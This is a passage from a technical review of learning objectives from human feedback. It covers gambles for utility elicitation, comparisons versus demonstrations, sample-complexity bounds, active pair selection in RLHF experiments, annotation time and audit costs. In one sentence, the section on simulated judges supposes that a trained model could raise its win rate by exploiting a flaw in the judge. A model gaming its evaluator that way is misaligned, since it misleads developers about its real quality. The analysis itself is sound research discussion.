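Comparisons can reveal a utility scale if the options are gambles. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the standard version, which gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A person chooses between an outcome x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is p, so if the person is indifferent, x has utility p.

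The learner can find that point by binary search. On question 1 of the three-question example, A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.9. The learner offers C for certain against a gamble between A and B. It raises p when the judge picks C and lowers it when the judge picks the gamble:

| Chance of A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.898 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
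| Judge picks | C | C | C | Gamble | Gamble | C | C |

After seven comparisons, the learner knows that C is worth between 0.898 and 0.906.

Gambles between answers to the same question don't show how that question's scale compares with another's, so some gambles must involve two questions. The learner can ask whether the judge would prefer to go from the worst answer to the best on question 2 for certain, or on question 1 with probability p. One comparison of the two improvements shows which is larger, and seven gambles show by how much. Doing this for questions 2 and 3 takes 16 comparisons, and placing C on all three questions takes another 21. These 37 comparisons show that C is the best strategy, which no number of ordinary comparisons could do.

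In the medical example, the judge would be indifferent between a certain improvement in style and a 0.2% chance of fixing the medical error. Thirteen comparisons narrow this probability to a range about 0.01 percentage points wide. But people may not know whether their point of indifference is 0.2% or 0.3%, and anyone who overestimates small probabilities would give a distorted answer. The method also assumes that the judge maximises expected utility.

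*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) offers a more flexible version, which uses pairs of gambles with several outcomes each and starts from a set of utility functions that fits what the learner already knows about the person. Whitfill and Slocum list gambles as future work for language models. Labellers could also compare whole systems, but Whitfill and Slocum think a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

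Gambles don't fully solve the problem of disagreement. They measure each rater's utilities on a scale from that person's worst outcome to their best, but no choice can show whether one person's range matters more than another's. To add up utilities across people, a developer has to assume how these ranges compare, such as by counting them all equally.

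## Do demonstrations tell a learner more than comparisons?

A demonstration usually contains more information than a comparison, but how much this matters depends on the target objective. Suppose an answer consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a trillion possible answers. If one is good and the rest are equally worthless, a single demonstration gives the learner the good one. A learner with only comparisons has to search for it because almost every pair is a tie. The search takes about 275 billion comparisons on average, with two new answers in each.

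If each choice instead adds its own amount to the utility, 40 comparisons are enough. The learner changes one choice at a time and asks which version is better. Between these extremes, the choices might come in blocks, each of which pays off only if every choice in it is right:

| Structure of the answer | Comparisons needed, on average | Demonstrations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 block of 40 choices | 275 billion | 1 |
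| 2 blocks of 20 | 520,000 | 1 |
| 4 blocks of 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 8 blocks of 5 | 68 | 1 |
| 40 separate choices | 40 | 1 |

The number of comparisons grows exponentially with block size, not answer length. In the last row, the demonstration may take at least as much effort as the comparisons, since its author had to get all 40 choices right.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar result for labels. The learner must produce a sequence of N steps with k options at each step, and only one sequence is correct. If a label covers only the whole sequence and the starting model does no better than chance, any training method may need on the order of kᴺ labels. With a label after every step, about N × k are enough. For 40 binary choices, that is about a trillion labels compared with 80, ignoring a factor that depends on how clearly the features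 separate right steps from wrong ones.

### Why copying the demonstrator can fail

A demonstration shows the learner how to answer one prompt. To answer new prompts, the learner has to work out what made the demonstrated answers good, and a demonstration doesn't show what is wrong with the alternatives.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each training prompt, though many others may be just as correct. The learner knows that the target objective belongs to a finite class R of reward functions, each of which marks some answers to each prompt as correct and the rest as incorrect. It knows nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

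Developers usually train on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. This works well if the demonstrator's habits belong to a small class of candidates. But an expert's habits include wording, layout and much else that doesn't affect correctness, so a class that describes them may have to be far larger than R.

Maximum likelihood can fail if only R is small. Say there are two candidate rules for reporting measurements. The strict rule allows only metric units, and the lenient rule allows metric or imperial. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration uses metric units, which fits both rules. Suppose a model copies the demonstrations on prompts it has seen and uses imperial units on all the others. It has the highest possible likelihood but gets every new prompt wrong.

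Suppose instead that the model must choose a rule and give each answer the rule allows equally often. A single prompt has 200 possible answers. The true rule allows 101 of them, a false rule allows 100, and the only answer both allow is the one the demonstrator always gives. That answer has probability 1/101 under the true rule and 1/100 under the false one, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule. The model is then right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees, while repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right.

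Joshi and colleagues prove that both kinds of failure can occur in the worst case. Pretraining gives a language model a lot of information about which answers are alike, so the model may generalise much better than these examples suggest.

### Learning without finding out about mistakes

Joshi and colleagues replace maximum likelihood with a learner that keeps a weight for each candidate reward function:

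1. Start with a weight of 1 for every candidate.
2. For each prompt, add up the weights of the candidates that count an answer as correct, and output the answer with the highest total.
3. Look at the demonstration, and set the weight of every candidate that counts it as incorrect to zero.
4. Double the weight of every candidate that counts the demonstration as correct but the learner's own answer as incorrect.

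The doubling in the last step is surprising, because the learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Without it, the learner would take a simple majority vote among the remaining candidates. A mistake might then eliminate only one candidate, so the learner could make up to |R| − 1 mistakes. The doubling lowers this maximum to log₂|R|, which is 20 mistakes for 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates.

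Suppose candidates with a total weight of 100 support the learner's answer and candidates with a total weight of 90 support the demonstration, including 60 that support both. Step 3 removes the 40 that support only the learner's answer, and step 4 adds 30 for those that support only the demonstration, so the total weight falls by at least 10. The total never rises, because the learner always picks the answer with the most support. The true reward function never loses weight, since every demonstration is correct, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|.

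A learner with m demonstrations can go through them once, save its state before each one, and pick one of the m saved versions at random whenever it has to answer a new prompt. Since it made at most 20 mistakes along the way, its average error is at most 20/m. It therefore needs at most 2,000 demonstrations for an average error of 1%. For a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence, the bound is

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m,

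which requires about 26,600. Neither number depends on how many possible answers there are. The demonstrator may even choose the least helpful correct answer every time.

The learner needs a weight for every candidate, which makes the learner impractical for the reward models that developers use. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings. Even without the constants, the bound for a 1% error would be about three trillion demonstrations.

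### Giving more than one answer

If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner is guaranteed only to do about as well as the demonstrator, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that letting the learner give two answers to each prompt restores the 1/ε rate, however poor the demonstrator is.

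Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so to get within one percentage point of the demonstrator it has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours. With 95% confidence, this takes about 1,700 demonstrations. A learner that may give two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both and one of them is always right.

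In general, a learner that gives k answers needs at most

(3 log|R|/log k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations for its best answer to be, on average, at most ε worse than the demonstrator's. With a million candidate reward functions, a 1% error and 95% confidence, that is 7,000 demonstrations for two answers and 2,200 for 32. The bound that Joshi and colleagues prove for a single answer, with no limit on how bad the demonstrator may be, comes to about 32 million. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the 1/ε² in that bound is unavoidable.

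Their learner also keeps weights. It picks its k answers one at a time, each time choosing the one that satisfies the most weight among the candidates its earlier answers leave unsatisfied. Because the k answers together satisfy so much of the weight, the learner can multiply a candidate's weight by 1 + k/4 when only the demonstration satisfies it, without increasing the total weight, and this leads to the division by log k. The advantage of larger k can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every candidate reward function at once, but the 1/ε rate remains.

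These results depend only on the best of the k answers, so someone still has to pick it. For the prompt with answers a and b, one comparison by a reliable judge is enough. A demonstrator who gives the right answer only 52% of the time might still recognise it when the two are side by side.

### Choosing from a slate of candidates

A person can't pick the best answer to each of the thousands of prompts a system handles every day, but the system can learn to make the comparisons itself. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) analyses this approach for a fixed model that gives an acceptable answer to each prompt with probability at least γ. For each new prompt, the model generates k candidates and the learner has to choose an acceptable one.

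The learner trains a comparator on pairs of labeled answers in which one answer is acceptable and the other isn't. For a new prompt, it compares every candidate with every other one and returns the candidate with the most wins.

Suppose G of k candidates are good and the other B are bad, and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one of each. If every pair is compared, each good candidate wins at least B times. A bad candidate can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones, so a good candidate has the most wins, however the comparator ranks two good candidates or two bad ones. Under the same condition, a knock-out tournament would also pick a good candidate with only k − 1 comparisons, since a good candidate could lose only to another good one.

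The comparator is learnable from finite data if and only if what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of winners is possible, where the winner of a pair is acceptable and the loser isn't. If every combination is possible for ten pairs, the learner can't infer the winner of any pair from the winners of the other nine. For linear rewards, the dimension is at most the number of features, because the winner of each pair depends only on the difference between the two answers' features.

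Choosing an acceptable answer can be far easier than learning which answers are acceptable. Suppose every prompt has the same answers in the same order of quality, but the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. The learner can always choose the highest-ranked candidate, and the alignment dimension is zero. A learner that first labels each answer as acceptable or unacceptable may get half the labels wrong on new prompts, because the old cut-offs don't predict the new ones. If it then chooses among the answers it labelled acceptable, it will often choose a bad one. A learned score that preserved the order would avoid this problem, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open how much such scores can achieve.

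Hanneke and colleagues use comparisons that tell the learner more than the ones people normally give. Their training pairs come from accept-or-reject labels, so the learner knows when both answers are bad and can discard the pair. A learner can't tell this from ordinary comparisons, and they list learning from those as an open problem.

### When good answers are rare

The learner can't choose a good answer if none of the k candidates is good. The chance of this is at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, and

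k ≥ (1/γ) ln(2/ε)

candidates reduce it to half the permitted error, leaving the other half for mistakes by the comparator. If the model gives a good answer half the time, 11 candidates are enough for a 1% error. If it does so 1% of the time, the learner needs 530.

Low coverage also makes the comparator harder to train. With 530 candidates there are about 140,000 pairs, and a single wrong comparison could let a bad answer win. To keep the chance of any such mistake to half a percent, the guarantee allows the comparator to be wrong on only about one random pair in 28 million.

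For a class of a million reward functions, standard counting gives the number of random training pairs that are enough. A reward function that is wrong on more than a share η of pairs will fit m random ones with a probability of at most (1 − η)ᵐ, so ln(|R|/δ)/η pairs are enough to rule out all such functions with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Chance that one answer is good | Candidates per prompt | Training pairs |
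| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 11 | 190,000 |
| 10% | 53 | 4.6 million |
| 1% | 530 | 470 million |
| 0.1% | 5,299 | 47 billion |

When coverage is ten times lower, the learner needs ten times as many candidates and a hundred times as many training pairs. Most of the increase in candidates is unavoidable, because even a perfect comparator would need 459 candidates in the third row. The increase in training pairs may come partly from the proof, which allows for the comparator's mistakes all falling on different prompts. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how few pairs would suffice.

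Long answers make low coverage likely. A model that gets each of 40 choices right 90% of the time produces a fully correct answer 1.5% of the time. At 80% per choice, this falls to about one answer in 7,500, and at 50%, to about one in a trillion. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find that the number of whole-answer labels needed for training is inversely proportional to the starting model's chance of producing the correct answer.

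They also tested the language model Qwen3-8B on a set of maths problems before and after such training. The trained version was more likely to answer many of the problems correctly, but on the hardest ones the estimated chance of a correct answer was zero for both versions. In a small simulated task, labels for whole answers similarly failed to improve the model on prompts where it started with almost no chance of success, while labels for each step did improve it.

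Demonstrations avoid the coverage problem because a person can write an answer that the model would never produce. The number of demonstrations required by Joshi and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on γ.

### A million candidate objectives

With |R| = 2²⁰, the different kinds of feedback compare as follows, for an error of 1%:

| Feedback | Number sufficient | What the learner can then do |
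| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons that each halve the candidates | 20 | Identify the objective exactly |
| Random comparisons | 1,700 | Predict 99% of further random comparisons |
| Random comparisons, with 10% coverage | 4.6 million | Choose a good answer to 99% of prompts |
| Correct demonstrations | 2,000 | Give a good answer to 99% of prompts, on average |

The first row meets the one-bit bound exactly. For a class as contrived as the three-feature judges, the learner would instead need about a million comparisons. The figures for random comparisons assume 95% confidence and a judge who reports ties and never errs.

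Comparing the second row with the last would be misleading. Most random pairs don't contain the best answer, so a learner can predict 99% of random comparisons and still be poor at picking it out. The last two rows have nearly the same goal, and reaching it takes 2,000 demonstrations or 4.6 million comparisons. At 50% coverage, the number of comparisons falls to 190,000, or about 93 per demonstration. All these numbers are upper bounds, so the true ratios could be quite different.

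The learner also uses demonstrations inefficiently. It makes mistakes on at most 20 of the 2,000 prompts, but it can't tell which ones, so it can't request demonstrations for only those.

### When comparisons reveal more

A demonstration shows which answer is best but not how the others rank. In the example with 40 separate choices, one demonstration gives the right setting of each choice without showing which choices matter most. If the system later has to give up some of them, perhaps to keep its answer short, the demonstration doesn't show which to drop. Comparisons between answers that each get a different choice right can show which choices matter more.

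*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for simulated robots. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the target objective selects feedback for a learner. In this paper, the objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as how often a route crosses lava, and each piece of feedback rules out some possible weights.

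With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more weights than demonstrations do. An optimal demonstration shows that a route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. Comparisons can show this too, and they can also rank two poor routes, or routes with different starting points. The proof that they rule out strictly more assumes that at least one such ranking doesn't follow from the demonstrations. This is nearly the conclusion itself, but the assumption is mild and usually true.

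When feedback is limited, however, demonstrations reveal more than comparisons. Larian and colleagues measured the share of possible weights that remained after between one and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback in a small grid world with two features. One demonstration left a very small share, because it shows at each step that the chosen move is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison adds only one constraint. After 15 to 20 queries, comparisons narrowed the weights almost as much as demonstrations did, but on average they didn't overtake them.

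Knowing more about the weights doesn't always lead to better behaviour. As long as the robot stays in the same grid, demonstrations from every starting point show it all the best routes, so the ranking of the poor ones makes no difference. That ranking starts to matter when the layout changes and the best route is no longer available.

Even unlimited comparisons in one layout may not determine the weights. If every route crosses the same amount of lava, no feedback about those routes can show how bad lava is. Larian and colleagues therefore have their teacher choose the layouts first and then the feedback within them. In a grid world with lava, this produced zero average loss over 50 layouts with either comparisons or demonstrations. The teacher used feedback from an average of 7.5 layouts for comparisons and 5.5 for demonstrations. Randomly chosen comparisons did worse, partly because two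 random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

Picking the most useful comparisons is easier for a teacher who knows the objective than for a learner still trying to discover it. The theory also assumes an expert who never makes mistakes and can compare any two routes, including routes that start in different places. For a chatbot, that would mean comparing answers to different prompts. Most preference datasets compare only answers to the same prompt, so they lack some of the rankings that give comparisons their advantage in the theory.

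### Asking an expert for the best action

Sometimes an expert can tell a learner what to do in one case without helping it with the next. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses among the same few actions for T rounds and can ask an expert up to k times which action is best in the current round. They give the example of a platform that moderates posts automatically and can send only a few of them to human reviewers.

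The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the single action that is best on average. Without the expert, regret over T rounds grows like √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. If the actions' rewards vary independently, asking the expert k questions reduces regret to the smaller of T/k and √(T − k). Over a million rounds, 10,000 questions reduce it to about 100, but fewer than 1,000 make little difference.

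If the rewards are correlated and the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, the expert barely helps. Regret is still of order √(T − k), or 995 with 10,000 questions. In the proof, each of two actions is best in half the rounds, but one is better on average because it does less badly in the rounds where it isn't best. The expert's answers reveal only the best action and its reward, which follow the same pattern whichever action is better on average. So no number of questions can show the learner which action to take when the expert is absent.

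Even when the expert helps, the learner benefits from the expert's decisions only in the rounds where they are made. The algorithm that Bacchiocchi and colleagues propose asks for all of these decisions in the first k rounds, where each does better than any fixed action would, and then makes no further use of them. The model includes no description of the individual case, such as the text of a post, so the learner can't generalise from one expert decision to similar cases. With such descriptions, the expert's decisions would be demonstrations in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, and the learner could learn much more from them.

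### Systems that outperform the demonstrator

The guarantees for learning from imperfect demonstrations ensure only that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator. A system that already outperforms the demonstrator satisfies them before it sees any demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma note that the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator can be negative, but their theorem gives no conditions under which this happens.

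Suppose a demonstrator gets each of 40 choices right 90% of the time and a system gets each right 95% of the time. If every choice counts separately, the demonstrator averages 36 right and the system 38, so the system would get two fewer right on average if it copied the demonstrator.

Several demonstrations can still teach such a system something if their errors are independent. With nine demonstrations of the same answer, taking the majority on each choice gives a fully correct answer 96% of the time. This method only works when there is a single good answer, because combining parts of different good answers can produce a bad one. It also fails on any choice that most demonstrators get wrong.

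Comparisons can improve the system even if nobody can write a better answer than it does. Suppose that only a fully correct answer is worth anything, and that the demonstrator produces one 1.5% of the time and the system 13% of the time. If the system writes 42 independent candidates, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one is correct, and a judge who can recognise a correct answer by comparing it with the others will pick one out. Recognising a correct answer may be much easier than writing one, as with a proof that is hard to find but easy to check. If the judge can't tell a correct answer from one with a single subtle mistake, the choice among the candidates is no better than chance, so the extra ones don't help.

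## How many comparisons do trained systems need in practice?

According to *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023), OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 30,000 instances of human feedback. Many worst-case guarantees require millions of comparisons for far simpler problems. Only experiments can therefore show how many comparisons a real system needs and how many a developer can save by choosing pairs well.

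*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest reduction in comparisons. A language model trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the results of conventional training on 200,000. A simulated judge made all the comparisons.

### Four ways to use 200,000 prompts

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, already trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final test, on topics from writing to coding and maths. For each training prompt, the language model generated two answers and the judge picked one.

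The judge is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human preferences. It scores both answers, turns the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and chooses between them at random according to that probability. The same judge is used to measure the win rate, which is the average probability that it prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's on the test prompts.

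| Algorithm | Source of the answers | When training happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Original model | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Latest model | After every 25,600 choices, restarting from the original model |
| Online | Latest model | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Latest model, with pairs chosen to be informative | After every 64 choices |

Offline training compares only answers from the original model. As the language model improves, those comparisons become less informative about the answers it now gives. Periodic retraining helps, but each restart takes a lot of computation. The online algorithm avoids restarts by slightly adjusting both the reward model and the language model as the choices arrive.

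After each batch, the online algorithm first adjusts the reward model to make the judge's 64 choices more probable. It then changes how likely the language model is to give each answer y in a pair, with a strength of

p(y beats y′) − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant. Ignoring ε, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a push upwards of 0.3, and its rival gets an equal push downwards. A penalty keeps the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

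Asghari and colleagues call ε an "affirmative nudge". Each pair enters the calculation in both orders, so without ε the upward and downward pushes would cancel exactly. Adding ε makes their sum slightly positive. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.

The language model also learns from answers that the judge never sees. It writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm uses the ones that the reward model scores highest and lowest as an extra training pair. The algorithm does the same for 64 more prompts in each round, so a few choices by the judge can influence training on many more answers.

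### How the algorithm picks informative pairs

Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. The online algorithm sends the judge a random pair, while information-directed exploration tries to choose the pair whose result would be most informative.

The reward model includes 100 small added reward estimators to measure uncertainty. Each combines a fixed random network with another that learns from the judge's choices. The estimators give similar predictions after enough relevant choices, but their random differences remain where data are scarce. They increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

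Each of the 100 estimators predicts the probability that the first answer in each pair wins, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. This differs from picking the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all the estimators predict 50%, the variance is zero and the judge's choice provides no information about which estimators are right. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the judge's choice provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

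In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

### Fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same win rate as offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work achieved gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. They also cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, in which existing RLHF methods improved only insignificantly when given much more preference data. Some of the tenfold gain may therefore reflect how little offline training benefits from extra data.

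Several components contributed. Online training without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training, but much worse than online training with one. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also dealt with the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Choosing pairs by variance then improved results by another large margin. The other algorithms gained nothing from a more complex final layer in the reward model, so that part of the new design doesn't explain the difference.

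Asghari and colleagues plot these contributions as curves without quantifying each one. The tenfold figure compares the complete method with offline training, so it greatly overstates what a developer would gain from choosing better pairs alone. The complete method also generates many more answers per judgement, which takes extra computation.

### From one million to one billion

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their method would match one billion with offline training. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after n choices with the formula

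w(n) = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b),

using separate values of a and b for each method. The exponent b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink as the data grow.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so reaching one billion means extrapolating the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices. The estimated gain is very sensitive to the exponents. A gain of ten at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million would be about 230.

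The formula also assumes that both methods would win every comparison with enough data. Hou and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt this for offline training. If offline training's win rate levels off below that of the new method, no number of offline choices would match it. If the new method levels off first, the gain could be much smaller than 1,000.

### What a simulated judge leaves untested

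Asghari and colleagues argue that their results may carry over to people because the judge is much larger than the model being trained, so its preferences are too complex for that model to reproduce easily. But the judge's errors follow exactly the formula built into the reward model, and people's errors may not. The judge also scores the final test, so the language model could raise its win rate by learning to exploit a flaw in the judge.

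Human preferences can also change during data collection. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that each answer has one stable probability of being preferred, and considers whether changes in the rater's state could also explain the choices. Preference datasets typically record only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so a learner would have trouble distinguishing such changes from ordinary noise.

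Some annotators are also more reliable than others, and Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method that chooses the conversation and the annotator together. This could add to the savings from choosing pairs, but an experiment with a single simulated judge can't test it. The tenfold gain doesn't seem to have been replicated with human raters yet.

### Uncertain pairs and clear contrasts

Asking about the most uncertain pair doesn't always help. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and another language model served as the judge. The researchers then used the chosen pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

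| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Small Qwen model against a large one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random, and made no clear difference to the reward model. Their two methods for choosing pairs with large gaps worked much better, producing better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000.

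The last row suggests that this saving has little to do with information from the judge. The method in that row uses no judgements and instead assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. It still produced the best language model in the table. DPO apparently benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad text, even when the learner could have predicted which text was better. The same pairs produced the worst reward model, probably because they were too similar to one another to show what makes answers better in general.

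This may also explain why choosing uncertain pairs worked for Asghari and colleagues. They used the judge's choices to train a reward model, which then scored many other answers, whereas DPO trains the language model directly on the chosen pairs. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO. Its method chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by the predicted reward gap. The paper suggests this is because the model's own answers already provide a rich choice of pairs and pretraining leaves little for active selection to add. The experiments covered one selection method, two datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

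### Why minutes are a fairer unit

If a comparison takes a minute, 200,000 of them take 3,333 hours and 20,000 take 333. But if the informative pairs take twice as long to judge, making a tenth as many comparisons only cuts the time to a fifth. They could easily take that long. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, about a 1933 order on gold, the two answers in the most informative pair have roughly four times as many words as those in the least informative pair.

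Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured the time real users spent teaching a simulated racing car. The users either labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, or compared two short clips. Some also gave a reason when safety decided the choice. The table shows what it took to train the best version of the car with each kind of feedback:

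| Feedback | Time per answer | Answers | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 1.66 s | 2,205 | 61 minutes |
| Comparisons | 7.09 s | 500 | 59 minutes |
| Comparisons with safety reasons | 7.88 s | 500 | 66 minutes |

In Kazantzidis and colleagues' driving experiment, comparisons required less than a quarter as many questions as labels but took almost the same total time. After the first 20 minutes of feedback, every version trained on comparisons drove considerably better than the one trained on labels. Comparisons alone didn't clearly keep the car off the grass, but adding safety reasons did, and took less than a second more per answer.

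Finding good questions can also take up a person's time. An earlier method, ReQueST, uses optimisation to create informative clips, and each clip took more than three minutes to create. To train its safest car, which was also one of its best-scoring, the user would have spent 102 minutes answering and 242 waiting. Kazantzidis and colleagues instead had the user drive in a learned simulator for five minutes and took the clips from those drives. When both methods used labels as feedback, their car scored better than ReQueST's, although the difference wasn't quite significant.

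Time matters even more when each option needs a physical trial. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people choosing between settings of an assistive device such as an exoskeleton. A user has to try a setting before anyone knows how it affects them, and Park and Collins allow two minutes for each trial. They measured how many comparisons the system needed to predict a user's preferences with 10% error:

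| How the next setting was chosen | Comparisons | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Most information about the reward | 563 | 19 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Boundary lookahead simulates the possible results of a trial and picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about other settings nearly tied with the current one. Choosing trials only to learn about the reward worked less well because the system might not have learned how to produce the outcome needed for the comparison. As the number of measured outcomes grew, that method eventually needed more comparisons than random choice.

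The 14 hours also depend on how fine the distinctions have to be. About 50 comparisons, or 100 minutes, were enough when the system only had to predict moderately clear preferences. Park and Collins have so far tested the method only on simulated users.

### Comparing groups and longer lists

Comparing whole groups is one way to get more information from each minute of a person's time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), ten experts taught a simulated one-legged robot to move. Each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes using an interface that let them explore the clips and compare groups. The software turned each group comparison into several pairwise preferences.

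With groups, the experts produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robot's average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten experts the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several experts found the group interface harder to use.

A preference from a group comparison may be less useful than one from an ordinary pair. In a simulation that gave each method the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the software produced worse-performing robots than ordinary pairs did. Groups that the simulated user picked to cover the range from bad to good behaviour did better than the software's groups. Counting preferences would miss this difference, just as counting questions misses how long each one takes.

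Longer lists have a similar trade-off. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that picking and labelling the most positive of *s* words took about 4.01 + 0.63*s* seconds, or 5.9 seconds for three words and 10.3 for ten. Choosing from ten words taught the learner more per question but less per second. Ranking took much longer, at about 4.4 seconds per word, but they estimated that it still gave more information per second as the list grew to ten words.

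### Are any of these savings exponential?

With half-planes and a perfect judge, the saving was exponential, and each tenfold cut in the error took only about 84 more questions. None of these experiments shows a similar saving.

The measured savings are mostly constant factors. Asghari and colleagues' complete method saved a factor of more than ten, and boundary lookahead saved a factor of 2.3. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' simulations, choosing the words actively instead of at random reduced the number of rankings by about 40%. A factor measured at one level of accuracy doesn't show how the saving would grow at higher levels.

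Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the saving will grow polynomially. If their curves are right, offline training needs a number of choices proportional to about n^2.2 to match the new method trained on n choices. Each method would still have to multiply its data by some constant factor every time it halved its remaining losses. With an exponential saving, the new method would only have to add a constant number of choices for each halving.

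The factor of six to twelve in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment is harder to interpret. The language model had gained 0.046 after 60,000 random pairs, while it eventually gained 0.120 with pairs that had large gaps. More random pairs might never close that difference, in which case no ratio of sample sizes would describe it.

Noise makes an exponential reduction in comparisons unlikely for fine distinctions, because near-ties take many answers to settle. A learner can skip the close pairs that don't matter, but it still needs many answers about the rest.

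## How should human judgements be budgeted for systems more capable than their overseers?

Developers use human judgement for teaching, checking and auditing. They teach a system its objective through labels, ratings, comparisons or demonstrations. They check whether a single output is good enough to act on. They audit a random sample of outputs to estimate how often the system fails.

A comparison used in teaching can influence millions of later outputs, whereas a check settles only one. A developer can use an audit to find out whether the system is good enough to use, although the audit doesn't improve the system by itself. Using comparisons can greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed for teaching, but not the number needed for audits, which can easily take up most of the budget.

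### What a random audit costs

If a system fails on a share ε of its outputs, then n randomly chosen outputs are all good with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The developer wants this to be at most 5%, so that a system this bad would rarely pass. That takes

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), or about 3/ε,

checks without a single failure. At ten minutes per check, the audit costs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Checks without a failure | Expert hours |
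| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 500,000 |

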